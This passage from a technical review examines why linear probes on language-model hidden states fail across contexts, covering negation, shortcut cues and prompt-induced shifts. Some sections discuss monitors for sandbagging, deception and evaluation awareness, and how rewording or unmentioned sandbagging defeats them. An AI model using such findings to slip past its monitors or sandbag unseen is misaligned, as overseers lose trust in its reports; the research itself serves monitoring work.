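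They also disagreed about whether this is new. Shah saw it as an ordinary spurious correlation, in which a decoder relies on something that happens to go with the property in the training data. Shah compared the decoder to an agent trained in a simple game where monsters were almost always present. The agent learned to collect shields and kept collecting them when there were no monsters.

Marks replied that shields and high scores really were correlated in that game. If the training games had made shields useless, the agent would not have learned to value them. But an XOR causes problems even when truth is uncorrelated with every basic feature. Marks conceded that one could describe this as a correlation between truth and its XOR with the context, and Shah said that was exactly the right description.

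They agree on the mathematics, and the remaining difference is practical. If most of the true sentences in a training set mention China, a researcher can add false sentences about China. But no choice of Alice's sentences can separate truth from its XOR with the speaker. The researcher would have to add sentences from someone else, and would also have to vary every other feature that might interact with truth. Marks doubted that anyone could vary them all, and hoped that most would be too weak to matter.

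### Where interaction features come from

Replies to the post proposed several causes of two kinds. The interaction may be a by-product of other computation, or the model may use it.

A by-product could arise when a model stores a combination of features for its own purposes. A language model has good reason to represent that a text contains both "Michael" and "Jordan", because together they name a basketball player. If each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent,

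a XOR b = a + b − 2(a and b)

A linear decoder that can read all three terms on the right can therefore compute the XOR, even though the model never computes it. "Alice" and "not" have no such joint meaning, but a model may hold many features that each correlate slightly with their combination, and a decoder could pool them. Marks thought this was the most likely explanation but doubted that so many weak signals would add up to almost perfect accuracy.

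Interference between features could also create a small interaction part, even if the model doesn't compute an XOR. Attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, have limited capacity. A head that carries two features at once may pass on a little less of each, so the model would represent truth slightly differently when the second feature is present.

Pure chance seems a less likely explanation because shuffling the weights destroyed the XORs, but it is still possible. One reader found that small random networks make XORs readable if the input repeats each feature many times, and real language models often hold several copies of the same information.

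One suggestion was that early layers compute many combinations of features because they have no information about which ones later layers will need. Shah pointed out that an XOR with "not" may be exactly what a model needs to interpret a negated sentence. Marks agreed that this explanation made sense for "not", but didn't think it applied to the words "true" and "banana", whose XOR was also readable when they followed random text.

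Either kind of cause would tend to make XORs weaker than basic features. By-products should fade as they combine more features, and training should devote less of a model's capacity to less useful features. The same effects would limit the number of XORs. N features can be combined in about 2ᴺ ways but form only about N²/2 pairs, and Shah expected models to contain mostly pairs. Interactions that a model needs would be exceptions and could be as strong as the feature for truth.

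### Negation, layer by layer

Negation is the clearest case of a strong interaction. Levinstein and Herrmann found that truth classifiers trained on plain statements could fail on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), traced the failure to two directions in the hidden states. True statements lie on the same side along the general truth direction, t_G, whether or not they are negated. Along the polarity-dependent direction, t_P, true negated statements lie on the opposite side from true plain ones.

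The directions t_G and t_P correspond to S and SC, with plain and negated statements as the two contexts. The concept direction is a mixture of t_G and t_P, with the sign of t_P reversed for negated statements. Bürger and colleagues found this pattern in models from the LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Gemma families. Averaging the two concept directions cancels the polarity-dependent part, which fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that training on statements together with their opposites improves generalization.

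For the city statements, t_P can be interpreted as whether the city and country match. This is the XOR of truth and negation, because true plain statements and false negated ones both pair a city with its own country, as in "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". False plain statements and true negated ones both pair it with the wrong country. A model could work out the match from its knowledge of geography before it takes the "not" into account. It would then have to derive truth by combining the match with the negation.

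If that is right, t_P should dominate in early layers and t_G in later ones. Poulis and colleagues observed this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a decoder on plain city statements at each layer and tested it on negated ones. From layer 4 onward, the decoder was almost perfect on new plain statements. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so it ranked them almost entirely backwards. In the middle layers, the same kind of decoder worked well on both.

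The share of truth-related variation in the hidden states that each direction explained changed across layers. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was falling.

Because variation grows with the square of a feature's strength, we can estimate ν from the ratio of these shares. The ratio is 3.8 at layer 7, which gives an α of about −0.6, and 1 at layer 12, which gives an α of 0. These estimates are rough, since the two directions may not be perpendicular and leave much of the variation unexplained. But they show that an α of −0.6 is enough to push the AUROC near 0 if the classes are far enough apart, even though the reversal is not exact.

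Layer 12 is also the layer that Bürger and colleagues studied. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in how the model represents truth. Marks's experiment used layer 14 of the 40 layers in LLaMA-2-13B, which is a similar relative depth. That may be why transfer to negated statements was poor there, although the two models could process negation at different depths.

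The early decoders must have used a feature that correlates with truth in one polarity and with falsehood in the other, such as whether the city and country match. Poulis and colleagues describe these decoders as capturing surface features such as sentence polarity, but polarity never varied in the training data, so it alone could not have separated true statements from false ones.

Models are hard to compare because a decoder's success also depends on the layer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trains decoders on plain statements about six topics and tests them on negated statements about the same topics, in Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters. It hypothesizes that success depends more on the model than on the type of decoder. But it tests each model at only one layer (12 or 13 in the smaller models, 33 in the largest), and a model that fails there might do better at a later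 layer.

It also counts any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalization. In terms of the expansion, this criterion requires only that the property part be longer than the interaction part. A ν of 0.9 would meet it, with an α of just 0.05.

A model can answer incorrectly about a negated statement even when a linear decoder can determine from its hidden states whether the statement is true. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with versions trained further to act as assistants. The prompts asked whether a statement was true. In every model, decoders trained on the hidden state at the end of the prompt distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly. Several base models still answered badly when the statement was negated, and further training corrected this.

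Laubrock located the repair in four of the models by swapping hidden states between the two versions. By the middle layers, the repair was in the tokens after the statement. In earlier layers, the statement's hidden states also contributed, strongly in one model. Laubrock concludes that further training mainly changed how the models turn what they represent into an answer.

Separating t_G from t_P solves the problem only for negation. S is the part of the concept direction that two contexts share, and adding a third context can split it again. For example, the general truth direction might contain an XOR of truth with "the text is in English", and no one would notice until they tested it in French. Bürger and colleagues found that their direction carries over to new topics and types of statement, but their results don't rule out a hidden combination like this.

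### Why training leaves interactions in place

Yang and colleagues show when a model loses its interaction parts during training, using a network simple enough to solve exactly. The network has one hidden layer and no nonlinearities, and they train it by gradient descent to minimise squared error. Its inputs and its targets each have their own property, context and interaction parts, all perpendicular to one another. Let ν_x be the ratio of squared interaction strength to squared property strength in the inputs, and ν_y the same ratio in the targets.

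Let λ be the squared strength of one of these parts in the hidden layer, and λ_x and λ_y its squared strengths in the inputs and targets. During training, λ grows at a rate proportional to

λ·λ_x·λ_y / (1 + γλ)²

where γ is a constant that is larger when the penalty on the output weights is smaller. While λ is small, the denominator is close to 1 and growth is exponential. Once λ is large, the denominator slows it down, and λ becomes proportional to √(λ_x·λ_y·t), where t is training time. Both the property part and the interaction part end up growing this way, so the ratio between them settles at √(ν_x·ν_y). The alignment at the end of training is therefore

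α∞ = (1 − √(ν_x·ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x·ν_y))

If either the inputs or the targets have no interaction part, α∞ is 1 and decoders transfer perfectly. Targets have no interaction part when they are separate labels for each feature, such as one for shape and another for colour. Otherwise, some of the interaction remains however long training lasts. For example, with ν_x = 1 and ν_y = 0.25, α∞ is 0.33.

Language models learn to predict the next token, and Yang and colleagues note that such targets can contain a substantial interaction part. This seems plausible for truth, because the text that usually follows a false statement depends on whether the statement appears in an encyclopedia, a joke or a quiz.

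More training can reduce the alignment. If the property part is stronger overall (ν_x·ν_y < 1) and the initial weights are very small, the property part grows exponentially faster at first and α rises almost to 1. α can stay there for a long time before the interaction part catches up and α falls to its final value, so a network that looks perfectly aligned may not have finished training.

Adding layers changes the result. Yang and colleagues solve the case of L hidden layers on the assumption that every layer amplifies a given part by the same factor. In terms of ν, their result for layer ℓ at the end of training is

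ν_ℓ = ν_x^(1 − ℓ/(L+1)) · ν_y^(ℓ/(L+1))

The ratio moves smoothly from its value in the inputs towards its value in the targets. If the targets have relatively less interaction than the inputs, later layers are better aligned than earlier ones, and the last layer of a deep network is better aligned than that of a shallow one. Take eight hidden layers, with ν_x = 4 and ν_y = 1/16:

| Layer | ν | α |
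|---|---|---|
| Input | 4 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

The theory cannot explain the results for negation in Llama, although the example resembles them in that decoders reverse in early layers and transfer well in later ones. A linear network can only strengthen or weaken parts that its inputs already contain. It cannot compute truth from "the city and country match" and "the sentence contains 'not'", because that requires XOR, which is not linear.

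Some of the predictions hold in nonlinear networks. Yang and colleagues trained small image classifiers (ResNets) on pictures of coloured shapes. After training, the shape directions were more aligned in networks with more layers, and in later layers than in earlier ones. Alignment also rose through the layers of DINOv3. But these are vision models, and nobody has measured ν_x or ν_y for truth in a language model's training data, so we cannot yet use the formulas to predict how well a given truth decoder will transfer.

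The type of nonlinearity matters too. Yang and colleagues analyse very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. When the targets contain no interaction, a linear network always reaches an α of 1, but a ReLU network does so only if the interaction in its inputs is no stronger than the property. As the input interaction grows far stronger than the property, α approaches −1, and a decoder trained in one context would misclassify nearly every input from the other.

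## Cues that predict the answer in one context only

A decoder can also fail because it relies on a shortcut cue, a feature that correlates with the property in the training data but is distinct from it. Suppose the true sentences in context A come from an encyclopedia and the false ones from a quiz, and the two sources differ in style. A decoder can then score well in A partly by detecting style, which doesn't help in a context where every sentence has the same style. Unlike an interaction feature, this cue would stop predicting truth if the researcher added true quiz sentences and false encyclopedia sentences to the training data.

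### How a decoder splits its weight

Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The first encodes truth and averages +2 for true sentences and −2 for false ones. The second encodes style and averages +4 for encyclopedia sentences and −4 for quiz sentences. If all the true sentences in the training data are encyclopedia sentences and all the false ones are quiz sentences, the difference of means is (4, 8), so the decoder gives style twice the weight of truth. Fisher's discriminant gives the same direction because the noise is equal and independent in the two coordinates.

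The score is then the truth coordinate plus twice the style coordinate, and its noise has a standard deviation of √5. The table shows how this decoder performs in five target contexts. A decoder that used only the truth coordinate would be 97.7% accurate in all of them.

| Style in the target context | Average score, true / false | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still matches truth | +10 / −10 | over 99.9% | 1.000 |
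| Neutral (averages 0) | +2 / −2 | 81.4% | 0.897 |
| All sentences in quiz style | −6 / −10 | 50.2% | 0.897 |
| Random | +10 or −6 / −10 or +6 | 50.2% | 0.699 |
| Reversed | −6 / +6 | 0.4% | below 0.001 |

When style is neutral, the decoder still gives most of its weight to style, which contributes only noise. When every sentence is in quiz style, the threshold is also in the wrong place, and recentring would bring accuracy back to 81.4%. Random style increases the scatter within each class, and the decoder is then right about nearly every sentence whose style matches its truth value and wrong about nearly all the rest. Reversing the cue makes the alignment −0.6, so the decoder ranks almost every false sentence above every true one.

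Exceptions in the training data help some decoders much more than others. Suppose style matches truth in only 90% of the training sentences. The average style of true sentences falls from 4 to 3.2, so the difference of means still gives style 1.6 times the weight of truth. If the relationship between style and truth then reverses, this decoder's accuracy is 1%. Fisher's discriminant also accounts for the variance within each class, and the exceptions raise that of style from 1 to 6.76. It therefore gives style only 0.24 times the weight of truth and is still 84.7% accurate after the reversal. So although the difference of means transferred better on the medical questions, logistic regression could transfer better when a strong cue has a few exceptions.

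### Why a decoder uses a cue it does not need

A decoder can use a cue even when the property alone separates the classes perfectly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved this for the max-margin decoder, which puts the threshold as far as possible from the nearest examples. This decoder will use a cue if the cue separates the examples nearest the threshold, even if it doesn't separate the rest. Logistic regression approaches the max-margin decoder when the classes are separable and the penalty on large weights is very small.

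For example, suppose half of the true sentences lie at (1, 1) and half at (3, −1), where the first coordinate is truth and the second is a cue. The false sentences are mirror images, at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A decoder that uses only truth classifies every sentence correctly, with a margin of 1. Weighting truth and the cue equally is just as accurate and increases the margin to √2, so the max-margin decoder uses both. It does so even though the cue alone would do no better than chance, because the cue has the wrong sign for half of the sentences.

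A cue's scale also affects how much a decoder relies on it. Logistic regression usually penalises squared weights, and a coordinate that varies five times as much needs only a fifth of the weight to have the same effect on the score, so its penalty is a twenty-fifth as large. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 training examples with a cue that was five times as large as the property and matched the label in 90% of them. When there were enough noise coordinates, logistic regression classified most examples by the cue and used the noise to memorise the exceptions.

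Their remedy is whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance. It doesn't require knowing what the cue is. Their formula for large samples implies that, in this simulation, whitening reduces the cue's influence on the score to about 2% of the property's, whatever the cue's scale. But whitening relies on examples where the cue and label disagree, and many training sets contain none. As the match between cue and label approaches 100%, the same formula gives the cue and the property almost equal influence.

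### Reversing a cue

The most direct way to check whether a decoder relies on a cue is to test it on examples where the cue appears with the wrong label. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. Earlier work had trained decoders to separate benchmark questions from users' messages and taken their success as evidence of this ability, although the decoders could have relied on the questions' distinctive format, which often includes lettered options.

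Devbunova trained a linear decoder to detect evaluation prompts from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using prompts of similar length for the two classes, and then had another language model rewrite users' requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The decoder classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluations, but none of the free-form prompts that stood in for conversational tests. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone without the benchmark structure had almost no effect, so the cue was the structure.

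A decoder trained on both classes in both formats misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognised all of the conversational tests. Hidden states therefore contain something that separates the two classes regardless of format. The decoder may be recognising topics or phrasing rather than evaluation awareness, because the users' requests all came from one collection of chats and the evaluation prompts came from other collections.

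*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether decoders trained to detect harmful requests relied on phrasing. The decoders were support vector machines, and they were at least 98.6% accurate on the original requests. GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content with something harmless but kept the phrasing, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The decoders classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless versions correctly. When GPT-4o also paraphrased them, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so the original phrasing must have triggered most of the false alarms. Alarming words could also trigger them, with false-alarm rates of 40% to 80% on harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

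Lie detectors have similar weaknesses. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight decoders from earlier work on three datasets that separate truth from something that normally accompanies it. In one dataset, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction while the false one, "[11]", follows it, so a decoder that detects compliance will rate the false answer as more truthful. In another, the prompt describes a scoring rule that rewards false answers and gives examples, which makes a false answer more likely than a true one. In the third, the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief.

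Each of the eight decoders failed at least one of these three tests. von Klinski and colleagues then trained a decoder on elementary facts together with answers that conflict with instructions, and it passed all three. Better training data can therefore stop a decoder from relying on a known cue. The result is weaker evidence about cues that nobody has thought of, because the new data address compliance directly.

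### Taking a cue away

Researchers can also remove a cue and measure how much of the decoder's performance is left. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) examines decoders for three behaviours: sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), sycophancy and bias. The text often contains direct evidence of the behaviour. For instance, a system prompt may tell the model to underperform, or the model may write in its reasoning that it will do so. After the researchers filtered out tokens containing such evidence, the decoders' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

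They also trained models to behave in these ways without mentioning it. On these models, the decoders' AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 for sandbagging, which is close to guessing, compared with 0.89. But these tests changed the model as well as the text, and a model trained to sandbag might represent sandbagging differently from one prompted to do it. Only a decoder trained on these trained models could show whether the information was missing.

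Regression can remove a numerical cue, such as prompt length, from the hidden states without changing the text. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether Qwen3-4B-Instruct would solve a programming problem. Over 444 problems, the decoder's AUROC was 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, so the decoder could have relied partly on length.

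To check whether prompt length explained the decoder's performance, Di Cicco fitted a regression that predicts each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state from prompt length, subtracted the predictions, and trained a new decoder on what remained. The new decoder's AUROC was 0.842. This procedure removes only the linear effect of length, but a nonlinear effect is unlikely to explain the result, because nonlinear models given only the length had AUROCs of at most 0.657.

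The control rules out length as the main explanation, but not other cues. The problems ranged from easy to hard, so the decoder might be relying on difficulty, which would predict success on this set but might not on a set of equally hard problems. Subtracting length could also remove some real information about difficulty, if hard problems tend to have long descriptions.

A more general check is to train a classifier on only the words of the text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a decoder as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both this kind of classifier and a rule that always predicts the more common class. Many decoders do so only narrowly. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a classifier using only word patterns detected sycophantic answers from Gemma-3-12B with an AUROC of 0.91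 to 0.97. The decoders' AUROC was only 0.01 to 0.03 higher on that model and 0.03 to 0.08 higher on Llama-3.1-8B.

Comparing a decoder's accuracy with a text classifier's is weaker evidence than reversing the cue. The two can be equally accurate for different reasons, so a tie does not prove that the decoder relies on wording. The decoder could also rely on wording and still win. The comparison is more informative when the wording is deliberately misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trains decoders to identify what abilities a request calls for, and tests them on 220 requests with misleading wording. The decoders on Llama 3.1 8B were 79% accurate, while classifiers using short word sequences or sentence embeddings reached about 62%, so those decoders had learned something that the text classifiers had not.

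### Statements in unfamiliar wording

A truth decoder can use a statement's likelihood as a cue, which is hard to remove because true statements in ordinary wording also tend to be likely. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured what happens as statements become less like familiar text. They added typos and stray punctuation, changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They estimated how far each version was from the model's training data using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model.

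On simple statements in their original form, a linear decoder on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. AUROC fell as perplexity rose, both for this decoder and for a nonlinear decoder and the model's own true-or-false answers. Translation reduced AUROC more than its effect on perplexity would suggest. Results varied widely between models. With the nonlinear decoder on simple statements, performance fell most steeply for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested, and hardly at all for Gemma 3 4B.

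Haller and colleagues trained a new decoder on each altered set and tested it on the same kind of alteration, so these losses are not transfer gaps. Negation did not lower the AUROC of these new decoders, although decoders trained on plain statements often fail on negated ones.

Haller and colleagues' conclusion that the models' knowledge itself is brittle may be too strong. A typo in the name of a city can change which city the statement seems to be about, and stray punctuation can change the last token, where they read the hidden state. They also chose the layer that worked best on the original statements and used it for the altered ones, so another layer might have preserved more of the information about truth.

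### A shorter prompt cost more than a new model

Decoders can also depend on incidental details of the prompt. Bakker and Louizos (2026) found this in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, while studying how to move a decoder from one language model to another. Because different models' hidden states are not directly comparable, Bakker and Louizos describe each question by its angular distances from a fixed set of 300 other questions, called anchors. Every model can process the same anchors, so a decoder trained on one model's distances can work on another's.

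The decoders predicted the correct option in multiple-choice questions from six datasets. The standard prompt began with an instruction to answer with only a letter. A minimal prompt had the question, the options and the word "Answer:", but not the instruction. Bakker and Louizos trained every decoder under the standard prompt and did not retrain it for the minimal one.

| Decoder | Average AUROC, standard prompt | Change under the minimal prompt |
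|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same model | 93.4 | −11.1 points |
| Anchored, same model | 93.7 | −8.1 points |
| Anchored, from another model | 89.6 | about 1.1 points |

Under the standard prompt, using a decoder from another model lowered AUROC by 4.1 points on average. Leaving out the instruction lowered the anchored decoder's AUROC by about twice as much, even though the model and the questions stayed the same. As a result, the decoder from another model did better under the minimal prompt than the one trained on the model itself, with an AUROC of at least 88 compared with 85.6.

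This comparison also helps explain the loss. Most of the information about the correct option must still have been in the hidden states with the shorter prompt, because the anchored decoder from another model performed almost as well as before. If the shorter prompt had removed that information, both anchored decoders should have done worse, since they read the same hidden states.

Bakker and Louizos tentatively suggest that the best decoders for a given model and prompt use predictive but brittle features, which stop being useful when either the model or the prompt changes. A decoder from another model has already lost the benefit of these features, so changing the prompt as well reduces its accuracy less. Similarly, in the numerical example, accuracy is already down to 81.4% once style is neutral, and a second change that also leaves style neutral does not lower it further.

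The selection method may also explain why the transferred decoders were more robust, since Bakker and Louizos chose each one because it did well on several other models. They caution that one set of prompt changes cannot establish that transferred decoders generally use more robust features. The effect also depended on the task, since decoders that predicted the model's own choice were much more stable than those that predicted the correct option.

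### A large drop without a known cause

A drop in a decoder's score between datasets is hard to interpret when nobody has controlled the cues. Tests of deception decoders on five open models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, show this using three datasets released by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation: role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 within a dataset and 0.468 over 30 tests across datasets. The cross-dataset mean is close to chance, although only 11 of the 30 scores were below 0.5 and some of those were far below. Decoders trained on role-play scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging in all five models.

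A reversed cue could explain the reversed ranking. The role-play examples are free-form dialogues and the sandbagging examples are multiple-choice answers, and even the smallest model's decoder was almost perfect within the sandbagging set, which suggests an easy cue. An interaction between deception and the type of task could also reverse the ranking. It is also unclear whether the small models represented deception at all, because they only read responses that a 70-billion-parameter model had written. Rewriting the role-play examples as multiple-choice questions, as Devbunova did with users' requests, would help to distinguish a reversed cue from an interaction.

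### When a cue is legitimate evidence

Cues in the text can still be valid evidence for a decoder. If a model writes that it intends to answer incorrectly, a sandbagging monitor should react to it. For some properties, the words are most of what there is to detect. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found that word patterns alone identified toxic text and jailbreak attempts with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98. Slurs are part of what makes a text toxic, so it is reasonable for a decoder to respond to them. Sentiment depends more on how words combine, as in "not bad", and word patterns detected it with an AUROC of only 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a decoder.

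The reply is right about monitoring as long as the cue also accompanies the property in the contexts where people use the monitor. Written admissions of sandbagging will often meet this condition, but the phrase "How to make a" does not, because many harmless requests contain it. Someone trying to avoid detection can also remove a cue, for example by rewording a harmful request.

The reply does not help a researcher who wants to show that a model represents deception internally, since a classifier that reads only the text could also detect a written admission. It also leaves out the models that never mentioned their sandbagging. A decoder would add most on these models, since a developer can catch the others by reading the transcript, but its AUROC on them was 0.51.

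## How a changed prompt moves the hidden states

Interaction features and shortcut cues explain failures one feature at a time. Another approach is to run the same items under two prompts and look for a single map that turns each item's hidden state under prompt A into its hidden state under prompt B. With that map, one could predict how a decoder trained under A will perform under B, and calculate the weights and threshold that would make it work there.

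### Five kinds of map

*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (Cheng and Kriegeskorte, 2026) sorts maps into five classes, each including the ones before it. In the table, x is an item's hidden state under A, written as a row of numbers, and v is the concept direction under A. The old decoder has weights w and threshold t. The last column gives the weights that would restore each item's old score, apart from a constant.

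| Map from A to B | Hidden state under B | Concept direction under B | Corrected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | x + b | v | w |
| Rotation and uniform scaling | b + c(x − a)Q | c·vQ | Qᵀw/c |
| Rotation and axis-wise scaling | b + (x − a)QD | vQD | D⁻¹Qᵀw |
| Affine | b + (x − a)M | vM | M⁻¹w |
| Nonlinear | b + g(x − a) | no general formula | usually none |

Here a and b are fixed vectors, c is a positive number, and Q is a rotation or reflection. D stretches or shrinks each coordinate separately, M is any matrix, and g is a nonlinear function. The correction for M exists only if M is invertible. The corrected threshold is t + b·w′ − a·w, where w′ is the corrected weight vector.

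A translation adds the same vector b to every hidden state, so it has no interaction part and moves only the threshold, by b·w. If true and false sentences shift by the same vector on average, the four class means form a parallelogram, with the concept directions in the two contexts as parallel sides. Zeng and Wang provide some evidence that such shifts are associated with better transfer. After they further trained models on sequences from their text version of the monkeys' rule-switching task, the coding directions became about 33% more parallel across conditions and cross-condition generalization rose by about 13%.

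Rotating the hidden states preserves all distances between them but can make a fixed decoder fail. After a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between the decoder's weights and the direction separating the classes is typically within about 0.016 of zero. Applying the same rotation to the weights fully restores the decoder's accuracy. Uniform scaling doesn't reduce accuracy once the data are recentred, because it multiplies the distance between the classes and the noise by the same factor.

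Axis-wise scaling changes how much each coordinate contributes to the score. Suppose two coordinates separate true statements from false ones equally well, with equal noise, and a decoder that weights them equally is 97.7% accurate. If prompt B multiplies the second coordinate by 5, that coordinate dominates the score and accuracy falls to 95.2%. Dividing the decoder's weight on that coordinate by 5 restores the original accuracy.

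A general affine map can also mix coordinates. Suppose the first coordinate encodes truth, averaging +2 for true sentences and −2 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The second encodes topic, which is independent of truth and has a standard deviation of 3. Prompt B adds the second coordinate to the first. The old decoder uses only the first coordinate, so its accuracy drops from 97.7% to 73.6%. The corrected weights, (1, −1), subtract the topic and restore accuracy to 97.7%.

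The concept direction has not moved, so a new difference-of-means decoder trained under B would do just as badly as the old one. Retraining with Fisher's discriminant would give (1, −1), because it always gives the corrected decoder when M is invertible. The transfer gap is zero if the reference decoder is trained by difference of means and 24 points if it is trained with Fisher's discriminant.

If M is invertible, some linear decoder under B does exactly as well as the old one did under A. This may be the simplest explanation of why a decoder can fail under a new prompt while a newly trained one succeeds. If M removes a direction that the decoder needs, no correction can recover the information.

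A nonlinear map can preserve the information but prevent any linear decoder from recovering it, for example by replacing the truth coordinate with the XOR of truth and topic.

Even if a changed prompt shifts every item's hidden state by the same vector at one layer, the shift can differ between items after a nonlinearity. For example, if the prompt adds a positive constant to the input of a ReLU unit, the unit's output rises for items whose input was already above zero and stays at zero for items whose input remains below zero. Yang and colleagues prove that both types of nonlinearity they study make concept directions less parallel. They also found that removing nonlinearities improved the transfer of linear decoders in DINOv3 and in Gemma 4, a language model.

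### Fitting the maps to real prompts

Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted all five kinds of map to real prompts, using three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) on three sets of texts and three vision-language models on three sets of images. One set of texts has 1,920 short stories in which topic and emotion vary independently. Prompt A might be a question about a story's topic, and prompt B a question about its emotion. The prompt pairs fell into six groups, according to whether the questions were open or yes/no, whether they concerned the same attribute, and whether the first was irrelevant ("What is the capital of France?").

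They recorded each layer's hidden state at the last input token. They used five-fold cross-validation, fitting each map on four fifths of the items and testing it on the remaining fifth. They scored each map by R², the share of the squared distance between the two sets of hidden states that the map removes.

The squared size of the change grew with depth, from between 0.0001 and 0.01 times that of the hidden states in early layers to between 0.1 and 1 times at the top. Replacing an irrelevant question with a relevant one caused the largest change, and swapping one yes/no question for another about the same attribute, such as asking about joy instead of sadness, caused the smallest.

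Translation explained the largest share of the change in all six groups. Affine mixing added the next most, followed by rotation with uniform scaling, while axis-wise scaling and nonlinearity added little. The more complex maps mattered mainly in middle and late layers, as one would expect if nonlinearities gradually distort an initial shift. In early layers, translation explained less of the change in OPT-2.7B than in the other two language models.

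The maps were fairly robust to rewording. In Llama, a map fitted to a paraphrase of the emotion question predicted the hidden states under the original question almost as well as one fitted to the original, except in the earliest layers. The maps were less robust to new texts. When Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted maps on the emotional stories and applied them to passages in different writing styles, the translation explained much less in deep layers. Transfer from the passages to the stories worked better.

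### What the task geometry shows

Cheng and Kriegeskorte also tested whether the mapped hidden states had the same arrangement as the hidden states under prompt B. When the prompt is a question about emotion, the hidden states for stories with the same emotion move closer together, and those for stories with different emotions move apart. Axis-wise scaling recovered part of this arrangement, an affine map recovered nearly all of it, and a nonlinear map recovered slightly more.

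A combination of translation, rotation and uniform scaling could not have succeeded on this test, because it leaves the relative distances between items unchanged. The result therefore shows that a new prompt stretches some directions more than others. It doesn't show how far the directions turn, although a rotation can reduce a fixed decoder to chance accuracy.

An invertible affine map can make emotion account for much more of the variation between stories without changing how well the best linear decoder can read it. Tighter clustering by emotion therefore does not mean that emotion has become easier to decode. To the extent that the affine fit is accurate, the prompt amplifies information that a linear decoder could already read.

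Cheng and Kriegeskorte also tested whether the maps reproduce the model's behaviour. They ran a model under prompt A, replaced the last token's hidden state at one layer with its mapped version, and let the model continue. Translation alone moved the answers towards those for prompt B, and each more complex map moved them further.

Some examples from the vision-language model LLaVA-OneVision show that a translation can change which question the model answers without making the answer depend on the image. Prompt A asked for the capital of France, and prompt B asked how many people were in the image. After the translation, the model answered "two" instead of "Paris", whatever the image showed. After a rotation with uniform scaling, its answers varied with the image. On five of seven images, they matched the answers it gave when the experimenters inserted the hidden state from prompt B.

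A translation adds the same vector for every image, so it can make the later layers produce a number but cannot determine which one. When prompt A instead asked whether there were people in the image, translation alone produced the matching count on four of the five images that contained people, possibly because the hidden state already held the count in a form that the later layers could use.

Translation sometimes has even less effect than this. *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* (2026) examines tokens that mark relations, in models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. Moving the mean of these tokens' hidden states from where it was in a corrupted prompt to where it was in a clean one recovered only 0.2% to 0.3% of the lost behaviour. Restoring the hidden states' positions relative to one another, without moving the mean, worked nearly as well as restoring both.

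### Why a good fit can miss the decoder

A map can have a high R² and still get the decoder's direction wrong, because R² counts change in every direction and the decoder uses only one. Suppose the coordinate that carries truth averages +2 for true sentences and −2 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Prompt B reverses the sign of that coordinate and also shifts every hidden state by a vector of length 20, perpendicular to the decoder.

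The shift contributes 400 to the average squared change. The reversal, which changes each item's truth coordinate by twice its value, contributes 20. A translation therefore accounts for 400/420, or 95.2%, of the total. Yet correcting for that translation leaves the old decoder only 2.3% accurate, because the reversal makes it label nearly all true sentences false and nearly all false sentences true.

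The directions a decoder needs may carry little variance even when the model depends on them. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to report two properties of its input, one a simple linear function and the other highly nonlinear. The network learned both perfectly, but in its last hidden layer the linear property explained over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one only about 5%. A map could therefore fail completely on the nonlinear property and still have an R² near 0.95.

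Affine maps can describe the sign reversal, but they are hard to fit to real data. Llama-3-8B's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, and each training set from the stories has only 1,536 items. The regression therefore can't estimate the map's effect on most directions, and its penalty on large coefficients shrinks the estimated effects of directions with little variance. The fitted M also has no inverse, so a researcher who wanted to reuse an old decoder couldn't compute M⁻¹w and would have to fit a map from B back to A instead.

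### Nine numbers in many tasks

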